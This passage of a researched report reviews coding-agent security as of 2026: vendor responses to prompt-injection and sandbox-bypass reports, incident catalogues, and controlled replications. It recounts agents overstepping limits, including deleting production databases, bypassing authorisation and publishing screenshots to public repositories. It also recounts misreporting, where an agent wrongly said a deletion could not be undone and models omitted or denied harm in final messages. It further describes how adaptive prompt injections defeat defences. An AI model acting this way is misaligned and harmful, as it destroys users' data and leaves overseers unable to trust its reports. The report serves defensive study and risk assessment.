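- LiteLLM, which routes requests to different models, was among seven additions on September 2, 2026. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) also names Kestra and Starlette.
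- Nx Console, an extension for VS Code, is the closest to a coding agent. A CISA notice reproduced in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity* describes how attackers distributed a malicious version through automatic updates and compromised a GitHub employee's device. This was an untrusted component, and the CVE number refers to the malicious version itself.

CISA adds entries often, so anyone worried about a particular product should search the catalogue for it by name.

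Langflow typically runs as a server, so attackers can search the internet for exposed copies. A coding agent usually runs on a laptop, and an attack on it can look like a developer running a command. This may explain part of the difference, since attacks on coding agents would be harder to carry out in bulk and harder to notice.

The catalogue's rules also exclude some real attacks. The instruction file that Forever found on a customer's computer was an attempted attack in the wild. But an attack can't be listed without a CVE number and a remedy, and Forever says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports research by Miggo Security suggesting that the catalogue covers only a small part of the exploitation of open-source software. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, warns against treating the catalogue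 as a simple checklist of flaws to fix.

A broader count also suggests that attackers exploit few AI flaws. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, published in August 2026, covers more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2%. That figure probably overstates real attacks, because Expel counts proof-of-concept code and high EPSS scores as evidence. Expel tracks 50 Claude flaws and highlights three, and the evidence for one of those three is a demonstration on GitHub.

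### What the vendors decided

Vendors have responded to similar reports in very different ways.

| Report | Vendor's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forever on Claude Desktop's browser | Anthropic declined it, citing workspace trust | Not among the flaws still open on October 29, 2026 |
| Forever on VS Code's browser | Microsoft declined it, citing workspace trust | No fix by October 29 |
| Forever on Codex's browser | OpenAI had not replied since July 27 | No fix by October 29 |
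| Cato on Cursor (DuneSlide) | Cursor rejected it as out of scope | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Pillar on Antigravity (two findings) | Google accepted both but lowered their severity | No patch when Pillar published in July |
| Pillar on `git show` in Codex | OpenAI accepted it as high severity and paid a bounty | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Pillar on OpenCode | Anomaly called malicious servers outside its threat model | Fixed in version 1.18.33, without an advisory |

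Anthropic declined the report that Forever filed on July 23 but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day, according to Help Net Security. If both reports described the same flaw, Anthropic judged it inconsistently. Noma may instead have shown an attack that didn't depend on the user trusting the folder, or its report may have reached a different reviewer.

OpenAI's responses on Codex also look inconsistent. It paid for the `git show` finding, but when Cymulate reported that the agent could rewrite Codex's settings, OpenAI replied that prompt injection was out of scope. In both reports, an agent already under an attacker's control got past an enforced restriction. OpenAI and Cymulate also disagreed about whether Codex asked for approval, so their dispute was partly about facts.

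A bug bounty can reasonably exclude reports that show only that someone can fool the model, because vendors can't fully fix that problem and would have to keep paying for new wordings of the same attack. It can also reasonably exclude ordinary jailbreaks, because a user who talks their own agent out of a refusal hasn't necessarily attacked anyone else. But these reasons don't apply to a report showing that a sandbox or command rule fails once the model has been fooled, because those restrictions are meant to contain a fooled model.

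Google classed the Antigravity findings as valid and praised the quality of the reports, but judged the flaws "difficult to exploit" because an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a repository containing an indirect prompt injection. Pillar responded, according to The Next Web, that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that coding agents create. Pillar has the better argument about the repository, since developers download strangers' projects all the time. But Google is right that the injection also has to work, which Pillar's tests mostly assumed.

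OpenCode's maintainers had a weaker case for declining responsibility. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes a similar flaw in Gemini CLI and Cherry Studio, which also connect to MCP servers and could pass a malicious web address to PowerShell. Both makers fixed it promptly. A developer who connects to a server has agreed to use its tools, but hardly expects its sign-in address to run commands.

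Anthropic has taken a position closer to OpenCode's on MCP itself. OX Security reported that the official MCP software could let attackers run commands, and put as many as 200,000 servers at risk. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Starting a local server requires running a command, so some of this behaviour is unavoidable. It is harder to decide who should check where the command came from, and Anthropic leaves that check to the developers who build on MCP.

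### Does trusting a folder mean accepting the risk?

The argument for workspace trust is strong in simple cases. A developer who trusts a project usually intends to run its code, and a project author who wants to steal keys can do so through the test script. If a report shows only that a trusted project can run code, the vendor can fairly reply that the user agreed to this.

Forever's browser reports also showed that Claude Desktop and VS Code already limited a local page to its project folder, but the limit didn't cover background scripts that the page started. Anthropic and Microsoft presumably added the limit so that opening a page wouldn't expose the whole disk. If so, the developer's trust in the folder is a poor reason to leave the limit broken. Codex had no such limit, so OpenAI could more easily describe its browser's behaviour as a design choice, though it would be a bad one.

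The timing of the developer's trust also matters. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes a reply that puts a malicious branch or pull request in an already trusted repository "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". On this view, a developer who trusted a colleague's project in January has also accepted the risk from a stranger's pull request that they open in June. Most developers probably don't think they agreed to that. The same problem arises in a trust handoff, where the agent creates the dangerous file after the developer has trusted the folder.

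Weizman argues the opposite, that the prompt gives users "zero protection" because an AI tool is unusable in a folder the developer hasn't trusted, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Weizman gives no figures for how often people click it. The best related evidence is Anthropic's experiment in which human reviewers missed most dangerous commands. The experiment tested individual commands, and people may take more care over a whole project. Still, Anthropic used it to justify having a model review commands instead, so it is awkward for the company to treat a single click as informed consent to everything in a folder.

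"Zero protection" is too strong, because someone who only wants to read a stranger's code can decline the prompt. The prompt also gives vendors a clear boundary to defend. Armor1's *What "Code That Runs Before You Click Trust" Means* describes several ways a project could run code in Claude Code before the prompt appeared, which Anthropic patched in December 2025. But the prompt does little for developers who have to work on the project, and most of these attacks target them.

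The user's click to trust a folder is therefore less decisive than either side claims. A vendor can reasonably decline a report if the attacker can do only what a trusted project could already do under the user's other settings. If the attacker also gets past a sandbox, a file limit or an approval prompt that should still apply in a trusted folder, that restriction has a flaw and the vendor should fix it. By this standard, Anthropic and Microsoft were wrong to decline Forever's reports. Google should also patch Antigravity, because its sandbox is supposed to contain the agent in projects that developers have chosen to open.

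### Commercial interests

A vendor that declines a report avoids the expense of a bounty, the work of a patch and the embarrassment of another flaw on its public list. Vendors may also score the flaws in their own products. Microsoft gave a Copilot flaw a 7.8, which seems fair, but readers should know that the score came from the vendor.

Security companies have the opposite incentive. A severity score of 9.8 attracts more attention than an 8.8, and seven findings released over a week attract more than one long report. In their overview, Cohen and colleagues also promote Pillar's product, which monitors the kind of handoff their research describes. Expel sells security monitoring too, but its finding that few AI flaws show signs of exploitation contradicts the usual sales pitch, which makes it a little more credible.

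A patch is more informative than either side's description of a flaw, because the vendor has to spend time and money on it. Cursor fixed the DuneSlide flaws after rejecting the reports, and Anomaly fixed OpenCode while maintaining that malicious servers were outside its threat model, so both evidently thought the flaws were worth fixing. A vendor's refusal is much less informative, since it may reflect a scope rule, a disagreement over the facts or, as Anthropic's two answers in July suggest, which report happened to persuade the reviewer.

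## Harm to real users: case reports and incident catalogues

In the best-known cases where a coding agent harmed its own user, the agent deleted or published something it shouldn't have during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. Attackers have also reached developers through their AI tools, but those attacks are less well documented publicly. Several catalogues now try to count both kinds of incident.

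### Replit and the SaaStr database

SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted the company's production database. Wang and colleagues describe the task as fixing a bug in a demo application. A code freeze was in place, but only as a written instruction, and the agent's credentials worked on the live database. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit's design used a single database for previews, tests and the live application.

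The deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025), but the lasting loss was much smaller. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it wrongly told him it couldn't undo the deletion. A backup existed, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin later said that the data was real but the application was a demo, and that about 100 hours of work had been lost.

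Lemkin described the events in public posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports, but they presumably draw on the same posts, so they shouldn't count as five confirmations. It is much less clear what the agent understood at the time. Fortune reports that it said it had run unauthorised commands, but only when asked afterwards.

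Within 72 hours, SaaStr reports, Masad announced separate development and production databases, with the agent limited to the development one by default.

### DataTalks.Club

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes in unusual detail the deletion of DataTalks.Club, the course platform he runs. On February 26, 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Claude Code advised keeping the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

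The deletion then took four steps:

1. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and started creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
2. Grigorev told Claude Code to find the duplicates and delete only those, which it started to do with AWS's own command-line tool.
3. Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
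4. The agent announced that deleting the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and ran `terraform destroy`. Terraform deleted the live database, network and servers.

Claude Code had permission to run Terraform against the live account, and nothing in AWS or Terraform protected the database from deletion. The automated backups disappeared along with the database. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. The restored copy had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. The incident caused a day's outage and left Grigorev with a support plan that added about 10% to the AWS bill.

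The agent was mistaken about what it was deleting. It said what it was about to do and why, and nothing in the account suggests it knew the command would delete the live platform. Grigorev could have stopped it but found the reason logical, and he accepts the blame. The account is credible because it embarrasses its author, though it doesn't include the full transcript.

Other records of the case are less accurate. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) has an AI-generated summary in which Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data", although the loss lasted only one day.

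### Screenshots in public repositories

In September 2026 the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. According to the report, developers had asked agents to fix something visible, such as a page layout, and to show reviewers the screen before and after. GitHub let people attach images to a proposed change in a web browser, but the agents used its command-line tool, which couldn't attach them. Some agents therefore created public repositories in the developers' personal accounts and put the screenshots there.

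The agents needed no special access, because a developer's ordinary GitHub login lets them create public repositories. At one manufacturer, the published screenshots included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features months from release.

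Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and Opus 5, using a private version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that reviewers couldn't see images in a private repository and that it wasn't supposed to add files to the project. It concluded, "so I created a new public repo". It had noticed that the repository would be public and treated this as the solution. Wang and colleagues class the leak as unchecked authority, which seems right because the agents got around a missing feature, and Glow doesn't describe any restriction that they broke.

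The size of the harm is uncertain. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) reports that Glow hasn't disclosed how it found and counted the images or whether outsiders copied any. About a third of the organisations had developers running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. In several large organisations an agent found gitshot by itself, but elsewhere a developer may have chosen it. The headline of Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) may therefore attribute some developers' decisions to agents.

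Mynavi News notes that GitHub's command-line tool has been able to attach images since September 1, 2026, so agents now have less reason to look for a workaround. The option doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves. Old images are also easy to miss, because in 93% of cases they were in repositories under employees' own usernames, which a company won't find by checking its own GitHub organisation.

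### Attacks through developer tools

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the extension's build system. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code ran when the extension started and was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, but a syntax error made the call fail.

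The malicious code in version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code was an untrusted component. The attacker didn't have to fool a model to get it onto developers' machines, and stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* lists the weakness type as "Embedded Malicious Code". If the code's call to the agent had worked, it might have passed instructions to the agent, which would have made prompt injection a second stage of the attack.

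AWS changed its description of the attack. It first said that somebody had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue had not affected end users, according to the copy in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). In a later version, copied in OffSeq's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild*, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to users. Both versions are consistent with no customer being harmed. The attack failed because of the attacker's programming error, but the first version suggests that Amazon's controls stopped it.

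The malicious Nx Console update was also an untrusted component, and that attack succeeded. By contrast, the instruction file that Forever blocked in a customer's Downloads folder was a prompt injection.

An attacker can also exploit code that an agent wrote. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lost an API key this way in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running agents on a cloud server, behind a dashboard written mostly by AI. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but an ordinary software flaw silently disabled the login check, so the attackers didn't need to inject any instructions. METR believes they didn't reach its most sensitive data.

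### What Wang and colleagues counted

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, then checked each one against the most detailed source available. They verified 244 of the 253 incidents they collected, 76 of them after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name. Sources contradicted two others, including a television deletion that headlines had blamed on an AI agent, and seven remained unconfirmed.

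They then kept the incidents in which an action the agent chose caused the harm, and which somebody could reproduce without training a model. This left 199:

- 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products. Of these, 76 were prompt injection.
- 72 caused harm in the wild. Of these, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injection.
- 28 came from vendors' own evaluations.
- 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

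Researchers and users report different problems. The researchers' demonstrations mostly involved stolen data or unauthorised changes. In the incidents users reported, the most common harm was data loss (32 cases), and the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21).

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, more than any other setting.

| Root cause | Coding agents | All settings |
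|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 27 | 82 |
| Wrong target | 21 | 25 |
| Unchecked authority | 6 | 27 |
| Instruction disregard | 6 | 8 |
| Untrusted component | 4 | 21 |
| Failure escalation | 2 | 2 |
| Goal overreach | 1 | 27 |
| Fabrication | 0 | 6 |
| Manipulation | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 67 | 199 |

Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 67 coding-agent incidents caused harm in the wild, but their totals set some limits. Only two prompt injections in any setting caused such harm, so at least 25 of the 27 untrusted-instruction cases, the largest coding-agent category, harmed no user. The second largest category is wrong-target incidents. Of the 25 in all settings, 23 happened in the wild, so at least 19 of the 21 involving coding agents must have been real accidents that harmed somebody, like Grigorev's.

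### Where the other catalogues differ

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 487 events disclosed between 2022 and September 5, 2026. It records realised harm only if a real party suffered a consequence, so it usually classes an attack on a live product as a demonstration.

| How the event surfaced | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
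| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Most entries in the registry are demonstrations with no recorded harm to real users. The few exceptions include a research demonstration that ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who hadn't agreed to it, and a vulnerability disclosure in which somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package.

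The two catalogues differ in how much of the harm involved an attacker. The fairest comparison uses the registry's records of generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted. Of the 81 such records with realised harm, 44 were attacks in the wild and 34 (42%) were failures without an attacker. The share without an attacker was 86% in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

Different rules probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, whereas the registry includes misuse. They also count the ten attack campaigns separately from the 72 incidents in the wild, and including them would lower their figure to 76%. Their collection runs nearly two months longer, in a year when reports of accidents grew quickly. Leaving out criminals who use their own agents makes sense for a developer deciding whether to trust a coding agent. But the claim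 that most harm from AI agents has no attacker depends partly on the catalogue's rules.

In a third study, *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues that users had filed on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use, with no attack involved.

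An issue could have several labels. The most common were violated instructions or constraints (221), destructive operations (134) and authorisation bypasses (100), in which an agent got around an access control, a forbidden-command list or a permission boundary. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, destroying 23 days of work. In another, Claude Code set up an expensive database for a small dataset, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

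Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. These ratings are based on what annoyed users wrote, and users are more likely to file an issue when they have lost something. Still, the 100 authorisation bypasses are useful evidence that agents get around restrictions even when nobody is attacking them. The study is less reliable on attacks, which it mentions only as background. For example, it says Amazon narrowly avoided distributing the malicious Amazon Q code, which AWS's later account contradicts.

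### What the counts can show

A catalogue can show that a type of failure happens and help people decide what to test for. Kumar and colleagues built theirs partly for this purpose. They found that one widely used set of 1,054 tests for agents consisted entirely of prompt injections, so it couldn't detect any of the accidents in their registry. It is much harder to estimate risk from the number of incidents in a catalogue.

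Publicity has a large effect on incident catalogues. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main group. Removing that site raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. A prolific researcher can therefore make agents look less harmful by publishing more demonstrations. Products with open issue trackers and many users also attract more reports, which may be why Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected and Cursor in 17. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose.

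Victims also notice some harms much more easily than others. Grigorev knew within minutes that the database was gone because the website stopped working. The manufacturer whose agent published billing records didn't know until Glow contacted it. The theft of a password through prompt injection is even harder to notice, since the thief can log in as the developer. The two prompt injections that Wang and colleagues found in the wild are therefore a minimum. The true number could be far higher, but the catalogues provide no evidence that it is.

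A catalogue's inclusion rules can exclude whole types of failure. Wang and colleagues require the harm to come from an action that the agent chose, so their 199 incidents exclude cases such as a malicious extension stealing keys without involving the model. This is one of the more plausible ways to attack a developer, so their figures probably understate attacks through developer tools. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. Because it leaves out accidents like Grigorev's, a reader who saw only this list might think that agents usually cause trouble on purpose.

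Unlike Wang and colleagues' scheme, the registry has a field for whether a restriction held, but the sources lack this information for 390 of the 487 events. Nobody can use those records to compare sandboxes with approval prompts.

Most importantly, none of these studies measured how many people used coding agents without trouble. The 547 failures are about 3% of the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas examined, which is a share of complaints, not of coding sessions. Wang and colleagues' eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, roughly a sevenfold increase per month. Agents became safer per session if their use grew more than sevenfold. Otherwise, either they became more dangerous or journalists and users started reporting more of what went wrong.

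Percentages within a catalogue can mislead in the same way. In the registry's main group, 54% of records about fully autonomous agents involved realised harm, against 8% for assistants. The records about assistants are mostly vulnerability reports and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, so this gap does not show that autonomy makes agents several times more harmful. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of report types, the share of records involving realised harm ranged only from 34% to 45%.

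Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the opportunities for failure. For leaked passwords and keys, the security company GitGuardian can count public code changes on GitHub. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises GitGuardian's finding that AI-assisted changes leaked secrets at about twice the rate of those by human developers in 2025. This doesn't prove that the AI caused the extra leaks. People who rely on coding agents may be less experienced, or may start more projects that need new keys, so they might have leaked more secrets even without an agent.

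## Controlled experiments on injection and on agents' own mistakes

In an experiment, researchers decide how many chances an agent gets to fail, so they can calculate the failure rates that incident catalogues lack. Wang and colleagues turned their own catalogue into experiments with ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds a reported incident offline and tests whether the reported cause leads to the harm.

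### Rebuilding an incident beside a control

The Replit deletion reportedly happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. If so, the same task should be much less dangerous when the databases are separate, so Wang and colleagues built both versions.

In the incident version, the agent works under a code freeze, and the user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. According to the README, tests and production share a database. The tests recreate the table of executives whenever they run, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. After each session, a program checks the data for harm instead of relying on the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. In 77 of the 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted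 or denied it.

The experiment estimates the difference between two harm rates:

τ = P(harm | do(hazard)) − P(harm | do(no hazard))

The "do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves. In a comparison of real projects, teams that share databases might also be careless in other ways, so nobody could tell which habit caused the damage.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%). Its τ is therefore about 17.7 percentage points, averaged over all the rebuilt incidents. Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-sol. Across all five models, harm rates ranged from 18% to 33% with the hazard and never exceeded 1% without it.

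The results behind these averages vary widely. In the Replit rebuild, the five models together wiped the records in about half of the sessions, while the records survived in all 15 control sessions, which supports the reports' explanation. But GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 further sessions, so a shared database doesn't make the deletion inevitable.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 96 of its 108 replications (89%), counting any replication in which at least one model caused the harm even once. The five main models did so in 57. Wang and colleagues reproduced the other 39 only after trying older or weaker models, giving agents more turns, or changing the builds, often to restore product details. The 89% is therefore good evidence that most of the reports describe something that can happen, but it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to repeat an incident.

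### Runs in Codex and Claude Code

Most of the sessions used a simple agent program that the researchers wrote, which might behave differently from a commercial product. To check this, they reran ten of the destructive incidents in Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each and without approval prompts. Both products repeated one incident every time and never repeated the other nine.

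The agents repeated the mistake involving iCloud, Apple's online storage service, which can leave an empty placeholder on a computer while the file's contents stay online. They copied the placeholders, then deleted the originals. The copies passed the user's own check, so neither model noticed that they were empty. In the Replit rebuild, both products stopped and asked for permission because of the code freeze.

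None of the 27 sessions ended in harm, but the average harm rate could still be as high as about 10%. Reports also leave out much of the session, so whoever rebuilds an incident has to guess at some of it. When a second AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall harm rate barely changed (11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33), but in 5 of the 11 cases the two versions disagreed on whether the incident repeated. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any one incident.

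Every replication also contains a trap that has already caught an agent. The 18% to 33% figure is a rate per trap, and the rate per ordinary coding session must be far lower, since most sessions contain no such trap.

Newer models may do better. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models. Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies on another 30 replications, so the model's rate on the full set is unknown.

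### Attacks compared with accidents

Wang and colleagues emphasise that all five models caused more harm without an attacker than in replications of prompt injection.

| Rebuilt incidents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker (48) | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Any attacker (60) | 13% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
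| Prompt injection (43) | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Untrusted component (13) | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |

The claim is true, but for DeepSeek the gap is one percentage point, too small to mean anything. Three of the five models did more harm when there was an attacker of some kind, so accidents were not worse than attacks in general. This was because malicious components worked so well. When a user asks an agent to install a skill, the agent follows the skill's setup steps, which is what a malicious author wants. GPT-5.6-luna ran one such installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. Some of these components do their damage as soon as the agent calls them, so tests of those components reveal little about the model's judgement.

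Known prompt injections caused harm surprisingly rarely. Twelve of the replications rebuilt public exploits of shipped products, mostly office assistants and other business agents. These caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions (about 1%) across the five models.

That figure slightly overstates the models' resistance, because it includes sessions in which the agent never opened the poisoned document. The hostile text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with a usable log.

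### Why demonstrations succeed so much more often

Forever's file worked on Codex in more than 90% of attempts, and Tenet reported an 85% success rate for its fake error reports. Several differences between these tests and ROGUE-AI probably explain most of the gap in results.

The demonstrators chose their text, and Forever wrote a separate file for Claude Code. Wang and colleagues kept to what the public reports described and didn't search for the wording most likely to fool each model.

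An attack's success also depends on details of the product. In four of the exploits, the interface automatically loaded an image in the agent's reply, which sent the stolen data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. The first rebuilds lacked this feature, so the attack couldn't succeed even if the model followed the injected instructions.

The model's age also matters. When the researchers later reran eight of the public exploits, some with missing details restored, the older GPT-4.1-mini was vulnerable to five. Each of the five main models was vulnerable to between zero and four.

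Finally, these exploits were already famous, so developers have had time to train their models against them and similar attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected requests in two of the exploits as attacks and refused. Recall of the news is a weaker explanation than such training, since three models shown the opening of each replication could name the right incident for only 12 of the 108.

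The 1% figure is the better guide for a developer who wants to know whether last year's exploit still works on this year's model, but the demonstrations probably give a more accurate picture of the risk from an attacker who can practise on the product.

### What the model developers measure

Developers test injections on a larger scale and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI generates many of its attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time and against GPT-5.6 Luna 2.94% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach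 to train Astra, so part of the gain may come from practice against this kind of attacker.

A benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company, gives the attacker up to 15 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's results come from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), and OpenAI's from the Astra system card.

| Published by | Attacks in the benchmark | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
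|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,130 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | 1,130 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | 1,130 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | 1,810 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | 1,810 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in the two comparisons, so the two companies evidently used different selections of attacks. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore aren't directly comparable. Sol's scores suggest that OpenAI's selection was harder.

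The kind of work an agent does can affect its vulnerability to injection more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. In tests where the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% succeeded at the first attempt. A low injection success rate in coding tests may therefore be weak evidence that a coding agent is safe when it also uses a built-in browser.

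Safeguards around the model can lower the success rate of attacks further. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode runs a scanner for hidden instructions alongside the classifier, so an attacker has to get past both.

For coding, Digital Applied (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, when attackers could adapt across 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic describes the model underlying Fable 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks. Both statements can be accurate, because the rates differ by a factor of about five but by less than two percentage points.

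### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may still fail badly against attacks designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against old attacks or with general search methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

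Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against a standard set of fixed attacks, these defences held the attacks' success rate to as low as 1%. The researchers then had a program generate variations of an attack, keep the most promising ones and vary them again. This raised the success rate above 95% against both defences.

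One winning text presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does little to counter this, because the agent still appears to be working on that request.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not study how much effort each attack needed, so their rates describe a determined attacker. Such attackers exist, since Tenet used an AI agent in much the same way to refine its attacks. The result applies to defences that work through the model's input or training, and doesn't show that an operating-system sandbox would fail.

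ROGUE-AI tested defences that check the agent's actions, such as command lists and spending caps. With these checks in place, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 3 of 144 sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 5 of 144. When Wang and colleagues changed the form of the harmful action to get around the checks, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 7 of 69 sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 of 69.

Checks on substance did better. In a replication where a tool's description changed after the user had approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the description, checked at every call. Tracking where data came from also worked well. Even with adapted attacks, only Gemini and DeepSeek caused harm, in 3 of 24 sessions between them.

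In ROGUE-AI, asking the user for confirmation prevented all harm, but the "user" was a program that approved only what the task required. Real people missed most dangerous commands in Anthropic's approval experiment, so confirmation prompts will probably be much less effective in practice.

### How a small rate grows

Even a rate of 0.21% can become a serious risk if an agent reads enough hostile texts. If each text independently has probability *p* of fooling the agent, the chance that at least one of *n* texts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

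| Success rate per hostile text | 10 texts | 100 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's test) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |

The *n* here counts hostile texts, which are presumably a tiny share of what an agent reads. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile. An agent that reads 100,000 documents would meet about ten of these, and at Astra's rate the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 2%. Nobody has measured the actual share of hostile documents, and the 2% depends heavily on it.

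The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an older model's measured success rates rose more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates for strong attacks on that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

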